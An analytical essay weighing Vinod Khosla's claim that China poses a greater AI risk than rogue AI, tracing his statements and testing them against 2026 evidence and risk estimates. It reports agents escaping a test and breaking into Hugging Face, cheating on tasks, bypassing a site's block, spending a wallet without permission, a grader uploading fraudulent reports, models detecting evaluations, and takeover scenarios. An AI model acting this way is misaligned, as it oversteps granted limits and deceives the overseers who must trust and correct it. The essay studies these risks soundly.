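# Vinod Khosla's claim that China is a greater AI risk than rogue AI

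## Who Khosla is and what he has said about China and rogue AI

Vinod Khosla is an Indian-born American venture capitalist. Many AI researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system could escape human control, but Khosla has argued since 2023 that it is far more dangerous for the United States and its allies to fall behind China in building such systems. He made the claim most sharply on 12 December 2023, at Fortune magazine's Brainstorm AI conference in San Francisco. *Billionaire tech investor Vinod Khosla says he's more worried about China* (Gordon and Murray, 2023) quotes him as telling the audience that China was "by far—orders of magnitude—the higher risk to worry about", compared with "sentient AI killing us". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so if he meant the plural literally, the danger from China is at least a hundred times greater, though he gave no figure for either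 risk.

Khosla came to the United States in 1976, took a master's degree in biomedical engineering and an MBA at Stanford, and co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems in the early 1980s. As an investor at the firm Kleiner Perkins, he backed the internet equipment maker Juniper Networks, and the investment returned about 2,500 times the money. He later set up his own firm, Khosla Ventures. In 2019 he became the first institutional investor in OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, investing $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* (Gordon, 2026).

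He has said that investment was twice as large as any other initial investment he had made in forty years in the business, and the only one for which he sent his own investors a letter of apology. He remembers China being part of the reasoning. In an interview Fortune published as *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he recalled that the Chinese company Baidu had a laboratory near Google's offices and was hiring away Google's best people, and that he thought the West needed a second serious AI effort.

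OpenAI's valuation had reached $780 billion by March 2026, according to Gordon. Later funding rounds will have diluted the 2019 stake, so it has not grown 780-fold, but Khosla still stands to gain from fast American AI development and to lose from a slowdown. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it does not show that he adopted them for the money. By his own account, he was worried about China before he invested, and that worry was part of why he did.

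### What "sentient AI" covers

Khosla usually calls the danger he discounts "sentient AI". Strictly, sentience is the capacity to have experiences such as pain or pleasure. Safety researchers mostly worry about misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. For example, a system trained to write software that passes a set of tests might learn to alter the tests. That system would be misaligned whether or not it felt anything.

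A rogue AI is a system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and escapes their control, for instance by copying itself to computers they cannot reach. Most misaligned AI does not go rogue, because that also requires the ability and opportunity to evade control. An AI could go rogue without feelings or malice, so even a correct argument that machines are not conscious does not address the researchers' main worry.

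Khosla does not keep these ideas apart. His September 2024 essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* refers to a "sentient, independent, malevolent AI", and only "independent" comes close to what most researchers have in mind. Elsewhere the essay discusses loss of control directly, including a "hard take-off", in which AI quickly outruns human control. "Sentient AI" is most fairly read as his shorthand for rogue AI of any kind. That reading also makes his comparison with China more serious, since few people would defend the narrower fear of literally sentient AI.

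Khosla calls the people he is arguing with "doomers", a dismissive label for those who think AI may well cause human extinction. Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*, contrasted them with the "effective accelerationists", who want faster development for the sake of the benefits, and wrote that Khosla sees the doomers as conspiracy theorists in tinfoil hats. The label covers both people who expect extinction and people who think a one-in-twenty chance of it is too high to accept. The description of doomers as conspiracy theorists does not fit Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio, whose warnings Khosla discusses in his own essay and whom he acknowledges as "godfathers of AI".

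### The record from 2015 to 2026

In December 2015, eight years before the conference, a member of the public asked Khosla on the question-and-answer site Quora about Elon Musk's claim that AI was humankind's "biggest existential threat", meaning a threat of extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Khosla replied that Musk's concern was "valid" but "probably more manageable than he might intimate". *Top VC Says Gene Editing Is Riskier Than Artificial Intelligence* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported that Khosla found CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, more frightening than AI. He pointed out that Chinese researchers were already using it on humans, mentioning China as a place where a risky technique had advanced faster than public debate about it, not as a rival in AI. He could not say whether computers would take over in 20, 30 or 50 years, but he thought it unlikely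 within five.

By the spring of 2023 China had become central to Khosla's argument. That March a group of technology executives and academics published an open letter asking for a six-month halt in the development of advanced AI, and by early May it had more than 27,000 signatures. Khosla told Bloomberg that America would lose out if it slowed down. *A top venture capitalist says China's ability to take risks* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him as saying that China could "take many more risks, make many more errors", and reports his view that democracy and freedom of speech were at stake in the race. He also said he "80%" suspected that Musk, the letter's best-known signatory, wanted a pause so that his own companies could catch up. Khosla was arguing against a pause, and had not yet said whether China or rogue AI was the greater risk.

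He did that in November 2023, after the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November. Altman was back in the job within days. Khosla attacked the directors in an op-ed for The Information, a technology news site, and Slashdot reprinted much of it in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*. He blamed their "religion" of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members rank AI catastrophe among the most pressing problems. Khosla argued that people who did not understand how companies get built had endangered free doctors and tutors for the whole world over "nonsensical existential risk". The board had given a different reason for the dismissal, that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and Khosla did not address that charge in the passages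 Slashdot reprinted.

In the op-ed, Khosla ranked the risks facing humanity. He called the chance of sentient AI destroying the world "vanishingly small" and grouped it with an asteroid strike. He rated biological warfare by America's adversaries a medium risk. Under "large and looming" he listed a technologically superior China, cyberwar, and persuasive AI that manipulates people in a democracy. Cyberwar and persuasive AI need not involve China, and he left both out of the one-line version he gave on stage a few weeks later.

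On that stage he granted that the risk of AI killing everyone exists and once more likened it to the risk from asteroids, but called it "sort of not worthy of a conversation to be honest", Robison reports. He also returned to OpenAI's former directors, calling them "misinformed" and saying the company was much better off than a month earlier. Reid Hoffman, another early OpenAI investor, made a similar but milder argument at the same event. He said society should stay in the dialogue about the risks, but that the important thing was not to "fumble the future".

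Khosla's September 2024 essay, at some 13,000 words, is his fullest statement. Nine months earlier he had said malevolent AI was not worth a conversation. In the essay he called it "probably the most significant threat AI poses" and one to take seriously, and wrote that a hard take-off "is real and demands vigilance". But he also described the risk from bad sentient AI as "small", complained of "fear mongering", and still ranked the risk of falling behind China and other adversaries as "far greater".

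These statements may be consistent. Khosla may have meant that rogue AI is the worst thing AI might do of its own accord, while China is a danger from the people who would use it. Or he may have used "significant" to describe how bad the event would be and "small" to describe how likely it is. He draws neither distinction. The second would also make his ranking harder to defend, because the danger he describes from China is the loss of a political system and of economic leadership, while the danger he compares it with is the death of everyone. Even if the first were a hundred times more likely, that alone would not make it the greater risk, and Khosla has not said whether "orders of magnitude" refers to likelihood alone or to likelihood and harm together.

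The firm's website carries an undated piece by Khosla, *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*. He most likely wrote it between the spring of 2023 and the summer of 2024, because it mentions the war in Ukraine, argues against calls for an AI slowdown, and shares several nearly identical sentences with the 2024 essay. In it he says that sentient AI may be something to worry about, but that an asteroid strike is the "likely larger" risk and that the threat China poses to "our system" is "significantly larger". In the 2024 essay he repeats the claim about China but says only that the risk of an asteroid strike or a pandemic "also exists". He had either raised his estimate of the risk from rogue AI or decided to drop a comparison he could not support, and he did not explain the change.

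Khosla's own summary of the essay, about a quarter of its length, omits the concession about the most significant threat. In it he wrote that "the real risk isn't 'sentient AI'" but losing the race to hostile states "or other bad actors". Khosla (2025), a set of slides from May 2025 also titled *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, is blunter. He put existential risk, AI supremacy and China on a single list and declared that "china is the biggest risk". This rules out reconciling the essay's claims by treating rogue AI and China as different categories of risk. On another slide he wrote that "the real nightmare is losing to bad regimes, not rogue code", and on a third he invited the audience to decide whether Mark Zuckerberg or Xi Jinping is scarier.

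In the Fortune interview of March 2026, Khosla's language about China was more warlike but less alarmed. He said "We are in a techno-economic war with China", repeating the phrase from his undated piece, and insisted on the word "war". He mostly agreed with the Trump administration on AI, though he opposes it on most other matters. Asked what was at stake, he spoke of socioeconomic influence and which political system would prevail. He said he could not argue that China's system was bad, only that he did not like it, and added that he might be "too brainwashed". He wished China no ill but did not want it to "dominate us with their AI", a much milder concern than a China bent on destroying the American system. When asked what had to go right to avoid a dystopia, he complained about a German rule that keeps robots from working in shops on Sundays and did not mention rogue AI.

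Two shorter statements followed in July. Khosla blamed American immigration policy when Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, topped coding leaderboards within a day, according to *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026). Later that month he replied to Musk's prediction that money would not matter by 2036 with the condition "only if the politics permits this great abundance". The post linked to his 2024 essay, as *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted. In that essay he called malevolent AI the most significant threat from AI and ranked China above it.

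These are his latest known statements on the subject, and they predate a shift among AI developers toward slowing down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told CBS News that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down". Altman and Musk agreed with him, and Gulf News, in *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, summed up the fear as one of rogue agents seizing the internet. Altman runs OpenAI, which Khosla funded, and in 2023 Khosla defended him against directors, accusing them of taking such fears too seriously. As of early December 2026, Khosla is not known to have replied publicly, and his July remarks don't indicate what he would say.

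## Why he thinks rogue AI is a small risk

Khosla has never published a calculation of the risk from rogue AI. In his 2024 essay, he argues that the risk is small because today's systems have no will of their own, training is making them easier to control, people can take away their powers, and there will be many AIs rather than one. In September 2024, most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions. By 2026, companies were running agents, which are AI models that use software and the internet to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The behaviour of those agents is relevant to nearly all of his arguments.

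### Whether AI can act on its own

Khosla borrows one argument from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. By Khosla's account, LeCun holds that current systems lack the mechanisms needed for self-awareness or autonomy and depend entirely on people for their inputs and goals. If a system has no goals of its own, it has no reason to turn on anyone. Khosla adds that AI is a tool people can design for particular jobs, so nuclear weapons and pandemics are poor comparisons.

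But an agent can do harm while pursuing a goal that a person gave it, because it chooses the steps, some of which the person might have forbidden. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the company's control during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes them as trying to cheat on the test. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own agents, four by Anthropic's and one by Meta's.

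By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the four cases published in October all took place in June, but that the company did not learn of three of them until August or September. LeCun may well be right that these systems lack self-awareness, but they misbehaved anyway.

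Sceptics read the same events differently. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, called the idea that AI will come alive and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense" in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. He compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he takes agents more seriously and wants people to focus on near-term problems such as cybersecurity and product liability. Korman (2026) similarly argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows the real danger is mundane, and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god".

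Kaplan and Korman are right that an agent that takes hospital statistics is very far from one that could overpower a government. The incidents are evidence of what agents are inclined to do, but much weaker evidence of what they could achieve against determined opposition. But the scenario Kaplan calls nonsense is one in which machines realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. That is closer to Khosla's "sentient AI" than to the misalignment that worries most safety researchers.

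### Whether AI will do as people ask

"Either AI is powerful enough to understand and follow our direction or it isn't," Khosla wrote, and he thought the pessimists were claiming both. He was answering an old fear that a powerful machine would take a request too literally. He has a good case against that fear, since current models usually understand what people mean.

However, his sentence joins understanding with obedience, and a model can have the first without the second. In another case Forlini describes, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, in order to finish its task. Its written reasoning raised the question of permission, then concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned". The agent that took the hospital data repeatedly produced text questioning whether its actions were ethical, but went ahead. Written reasoning is an imperfect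 guide to what drives a model, but the right objection came up in both cases, so a failure to understand is an unlikely explanation. Khosla partly concedes this when he says in the same passage that "fully independent AI" may pose larger risks than misunderstanding does.

The way companies train these models is a better explanation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that it scores well with the second. For long tasks, companies often use automated graders that check whether the agent got the result. Both methods strengthen whatever behaviour earned a high score, including cheating that the grader missed. In an essay that Forlini quotes, Yoshua Bengio wrote that there is reason to believe OpenAI's training had rewarded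 successful cheating before the Hugging Face break-in. In the hospital case, OpenAI found that its grader had not consistently flagged the agent's behaviour as a problem.

Khosla cites human feedback and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, as signs of progress. Human feedback helped turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. Researchers can also inspect models in ways they could not a few years ago, and Khosla expects complaints about uncontrollable "black box systems" to fade within a decade. In response to its incidents, OpenAI cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. Even so, on 6 October one of its grader models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

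Another difficulty is that a model may behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested. In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whom Khosla cites in his essay, said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

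Khosla's most promising technical argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell wants developers to build AI that is uncertain about what people want and therefore keeps checking with them. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the owner 10. Acting at once gives an expected gain of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If the machine asks first, and the owner vetoes the plan whenever it is bad, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. A machine built to serve its owner therefore does better by asking, and by letting the owner switch it off.

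The incentive to ask shrinks as the machine becomes more confident. At 99% confidence, it can expect 9.8 points from acting and 9.9 from asking, so a slight delay, or an owner who sometimes vetoes good plans, would make acting alone the better choice. More importantly, Russell was proposing a way to build AI, and the leading companies have not built their models that way. They train a model on huge amounts of text and then reward it for good results. An agent that is unsure whether it has permission and proceeds anyway is doing what Russell's design is supposed to prevent.

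Khosla wrote that this approach makes it "improbable for AI to go rogue", then added that success is "not automatic or guaranteed". The second statement is closer to Russell's position. Russell also signed the March 2023 open letter that Khosla spoke out against.

### Whether people could stop it

Khosla also expects people to keep the power to revoke an AI's authority to make decisions. He is usually right. A hospital that dislikes its diagnostic software can stop using it, and OpenAI restricted its agents once it knew what they had done. But a company can withdraw a system's powers only if it knows the system is misbehaving and can still reach it. OpenAI took months to discover some cases of misbehavior by its agents. Khosla wrote that the law should require "off switches" after research and testing, which suggests that he did not think they were already in place.

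A more capable system might also resist. Christiano argues that it could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, he said in the lectures Gibbs covered, a person on the street might not be able to tell whether the trouble came from AI, a government abusing AI or a technology company. This is conjecture about systems that do not yet exist, but it shows that Khosla's argument assumes people would agree on when to use the switch.

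He also writes that there will be many AIs, so it is unlikely that all of them would turn against humanity at the same time. He imagines every person having a personal AI that protects them from everyone else's. How much this reduces the risk depends on whether the AIs fail independently. If five systems each have an independent one-in-ten chance of being dangerously misaligned, the chance that all five are misaligned is one in 100,000. If the misalignment comes from a single flaw in a training method they share, the chance that all five are misaligned is one in ten.

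The leading companies train their models in similar ways, and the 2026 incidents look more like a shared flaw than independent accidents. Three rival companies disclosed break-ins by their agents within a few weeks of one another. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also been communicating and collaborating with one another before the Hugging Face attack. There is no sign that agents from different companies worked together, so Khosla's idea that AIs would check one another still partly holds. But he sets the bar too high when he asks whether all AIs would turn on humans at once, because one would be enough if it were much more capable than the rest.

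### How large the risk looked in 2026

Khosla cited Christiano, then head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, for the view that alignment problems are real but solvable, and that researchers are gradually dealing with them. Christiano helped invent training from human feedback, so his opinion of it is worth taking seriously. But in November 2026 he opened a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

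Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems running the world in pursuit of their own goals, where people trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require extinction. A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said there was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". According to Patel's summary, Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything).

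Christiano can believe all this and still think alignment is solvable, because he fears that powerful AI will arrive before the solution does. He is alarmed partly by the speed of recent progress, including hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. His percentages are one expert's judgement, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. Still, they mean that Khosla can no longer cite him in support of the view that the risk is small.

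The best recent support for Khosla's low estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low". In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was a low risk as of July. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

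The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Khosla's optimism rests largely on training and human control, the two things that reassured the reviewers least. They called Anthropic's internal report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from that report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so it cannot settle the matter.

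If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, that is reassuring only while they stay limited. In November, METR again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, in a companion report titled *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But it also thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that the abilities relevant to such research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

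### Asteroids, one percent and the size of the loss

Khosla has put the risk from rogue AI at two very different levels. The first comes from the asteroid comparison he made on stage in December 2023. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investor Vinod Khosla Says China Is More Likely To Kill Us* reports that he repeated the comparison on a podcast around that time, but also complained that people dwell on "this one percent probability of something bad happening" and ignore the benefits. He may not have meant extinction by "something bad", and the one percent may have been a figure of speech.

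Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that an asteroid or comet has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. A 1 percent risk would be 10,000 times as high. Ord put the risk from misaligned AI over the same period at one in ten, or about 100,000 times the asteroid risk.

Surveys also give estimates far above the asteroid risk. Smith cites a 2024 paper by Grace and colleagues, who asked thousands of AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% to 10%, depending on the wording, and the average was between 15% and 20%. People who answer such surveys may be unusually worried, and expertise in building AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records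 gave a much lower median estimate of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. Of these groups, the forecasters are closest to Khosla, but their estimate is still thousands of times the asteroid risk. The survey and the tournament both predate the AI agents of 2026.

The table applies Khosla's "orders of magnitude", taken as a factor of 100, to each estimate. The last column is based on an assumed 50% chance that the United States loses the AI race. It shows how bad that loss would have to be, as a share of how bad extinction would be, for the two risks to be equal when both likelihood and harm are counted.

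| Source of the estimate | Risk from rogue AI | A hundred times that | Harm from a lost race needed for equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla's asteroid comparison, with Ord's odds | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.0002% of extinction |
| Tournament forecasters | 0.38% | 38% | 0.8% |
| Khosla's podcast remark, in IBTimes UK | 1% | 100% | 2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | impossible | 6% |
| AI researchers' median, in Smith | 5–10% | impossible | 10–20% |
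| Christiano, in Patel | 10% | impossible | 20% |

The rows can be compared only roughly because they cover different periods, from one year to a century, and Christiano's figure is for takeover rather than extinction. If the risk from rogue AI is as low as the asteroid risk, Khosla's claim requires only a one-in-10,000 danger from China. If it is one percent, the danger from China would have to be a certainty. If it is any higher, the claim fails if it concerns likelihood alone, because no probability can exceed 100%.

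The claim of "orders of magnitude" is harder to defend when harm is counted as well as probability. If the chance of extinction from rogue AI is 1% and the chance of losing the race to China is 50%, losing would have to be twice as bad as extinction to be a hundred times the greater risk. Extinction would also rule out all later generations, whereas people might eventually recover from a lost race. But someone who accepts the researchers' 5% estimate for rogue AI and the 50% chance of losing could still agree with Khosla that China is the greater risk, provided they think losing would be more than a tenth as bad as extinction.

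His final argument is that the benefits of AI, such as nearly free doctors and tutors, outweigh a small risk, and he accuses the doomers of "errant risk/reward arithmetic". But most people who want a slowdown would only delay those benefits, so the risk should be weighed against the harm done by the delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean six million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, leaving aside future generations and anything China might do in the meantime. Removing a tenth of a 1% risk would be enough, but if the risk were as small as the risk from asteroids, even eliminating it would not be.

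## Why he thinks losing the AI race to China is a large risk

Khosla supports his high estimate of the danger from China with a causal argument, not figures. In his 2024 essay, he argued that the country that leads in AI over the next two decades will control how the technology and its economic benefits spread around the world. He wrote that this country will gain economic power, turn it into political power, and "likely anoint the world's political system". He named Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America as the regions at stake, and added Europe in a March 2026 interview with Fortune.

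He also says China could do harm more directly, by using bots to covertly persuade Western voters and by conducting surveillance through telecom networks. He argues that China may become more dangerous once its power has peaked.

### From a lead in AI to political influence

At a Stanford event described in APARC's *Vinod Khosla Shares Insights Into Future of Sino-American Tech Competition*, Khosla said that developing countries would badly want AI services such as free doctors and tutors, so whoever supplied them would gain soft power (influence through attraction rather than force). For example, a government whose clinics and schools ran on Chinese AI might hesitate to criticise Beijing, and its students might learn Beijing's account of Taiwan.

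But a country can supply AI to others without leading the race. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies were already moving from premium American models to cheaper Chinese ones before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Kimi K3's successor costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 to Opus's 58 on a widely used index when it launched in October. A clinic in Nairobi may well prefer the cheaper model. So Khosla is right that China could gain influence through AI, but an American lead would not prevent it.

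The weakest step in Khosla's argument is the one from influence to political systems, and he has given a reason to doubt it. At Stanford he complained that open-source technology lets foreign nations benefit without changing their values. China is the obvious example. It grew rich partly with American computers and software but remained a one-party state. If China could do that, Kenya or Brazil could presumably use Chinese AI and remain democracies.

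Khosla could answer that AI is different because people use it to teach children and answer political questions, so it passes on its maker's values. That worry is fair for a model trained to suit Chinese censors. However, the leading Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and retrain them, and a country that distrusts their answers on politics can still use them for medicine.

### How far behind China is

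In July 2026, many people in Silicon Valley thought China had nearly caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website or app). Shen (2026), in the South China Morning Post, put the remaining gap at "a matter of weeks".

Government testers found a larger gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports how models performed in a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. The testers also gave the models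 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best models used about 20 of them to run code of their choosing, the most serious outcome, and Kimi K3 did so with none.

Other researchers have expressed the gap as a length of time. The table compares estimates from CAISI, UK AISI, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Raschka (2026), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by Barry for the research group Epoch AI.

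| Estimate | Chinese model | Abilities tested | Time behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days at release |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

Raschka measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a general index and finding the first public closed model that matched it. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows each day until a better open model is released. None appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days.

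Barry's figure is about twice as long, mainly because he measured a different ability, hacking. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, so Chinese models seem to be weaker at hacking than at most other things. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported Barry's estimate in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, when the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

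These estimates leave out models that companies have not released, and American companies may be holding back stronger ones. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the United States leads by six to nine months and has about seven times China's computing capacity. The computing estimate is consistent with Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), who found in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

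China is therefore a close follower, and Khosla has reason to worry that it could take the lead. If the United States alone paused for six months and Chinese companies kept up their pace, a three-month American lead would disappear. But Elgan (2026), in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, points out that Chinese developers rely partly on "distillation", training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Without new American models to learn from, they would probably slow down too.

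### Whether a lead would mean domination

American companies have been ahead by some months throughout the period these estimates cover, and that has not allowed the United States to dictate to China. A Chinese lead of the same size would not by itself give China that power over the United States, so Khosla's argument depends on China gaining a much larger lead or a lasting one.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what kind of lead matters, since one country might have the best model while another has more robots, better drones or wider use of AI in its factories. He argues that a lead matters only if it lets one side do something specific that the other cannot counter, such as a cyberattack on weapons systems that the victim can neither detect nor recover from. Even then, an advantage that disappears with the next model release is worth little. A country whose model scores highly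 on tests also still needs minerals, factories and trained crews to build and use drones.

Bauschard made this objection to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but it applies even more strongly to Khosla, who says less about how a lead would turn into power. Past alarms also give some reason to treat Khosla's claim with caution. Liu and Widder (2026) recall in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Senator Chuck Schumer spoke of a "Sputnik moment" after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025. American companies were still ahead nearly two years later.

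One reply is that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because better AI builds better AI. *The AI danger that matters most?*, a Washington Post column (Thiessen, 2026), quotes this argument from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, a defence company that sells AI-driven weapons. If he is right, even a three-month lead could become decisive.

So far, the followers have been catching up. UK AISI found that open models had cut their lag in cybersecurity from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. But the gap in ability can widen even as the lag in months shrinks. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month lag represents as large a gap in ability as a six-month lag did before. Brose's argument could therefore become true once AI does most AI research, even though it does not describe the past few years.

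Amodei explains better than Khosla how China would use a lead in AI. In a September 2026 essay that Bauschard quotes, he warned that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. This avoids the weakest step in Khosla's argument, because force does not depend on winning people over with free doctors. When Fortune asked Khosla whether the danger was ideological or a matter of "war devices", he chose socioeconomic influence, which is the harder case to make. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* adds that the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and, like Khosla, has an interest in this argument.

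But Amodei does not share Khosla's view that rogue AI is a small risk. His January 2026 essay listed AI seizing power among the plausible disasters, alongside repression by autocratic states, according to Semafor. In the September essay, the first danger he saw in a Chinese lead was that Chinese developers would risk building misaligned AI.

Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that governments will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances. This is a serious problem for Khosla's ranking, because China could dominate the world through AI only if AI were extremely powerful, and in that case losing control of it would also be much more dangerous. If AI turns out to be weaker, both risks shrink. Khosla can still argue that China is the greater risk, but he can't assume that AI is much more powerful when he discusses China than when he discusses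 rogue systems.

### Bots that persuade voters

In December 2023, Khosla gave a 95% chance that AI would be influential in the 2024 American election, a prediction specific enough to check. Gordon and Murray's report for Fortune tied the figure to Chinese bots, while *An army of 100 million bots and deepfakes* (Oreskovic, 2023), also for Fortune, tied it to generative AI in general. It quotes Khosla as saying he would "be surprised if there aren't 100 million or more bots", each trying to sway voters one-on-one.

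Three weeks before the vote, GZERO Media (2024) reported that AI's effects had been minimal so far, although Microsoft and OpenAI said they had disrupted influence campaigns from China, Iran and Russia. That autumn, American intelligence officials said China was trying to influence some congressional races but not the presidential one.

Reviews after the vote reached similar conclusions. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the American result, but cautioned that there was little data on how such material affects voters. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 uses of AI in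 elections around the world and found that half involved no intent to deceive.

These reviews mostly covered public posts, whereas Khosla had predicted private conversations, which are harder to observe. Still, about 155 million Americans voted, so his forecast implied roughly two bots for every three voters, and an operation of that size would have been hard to miss. He was almost certainly wrong about the number of bots. Nobody has shown that AI influenced the election, though the evidence is too limited to rule out a small effect.

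Experiments since then suggest that the mechanism is real. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025 by Hause Lin and colleagues, describes an experiment in which about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot about two months before the 2024 election. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by around 10 points.

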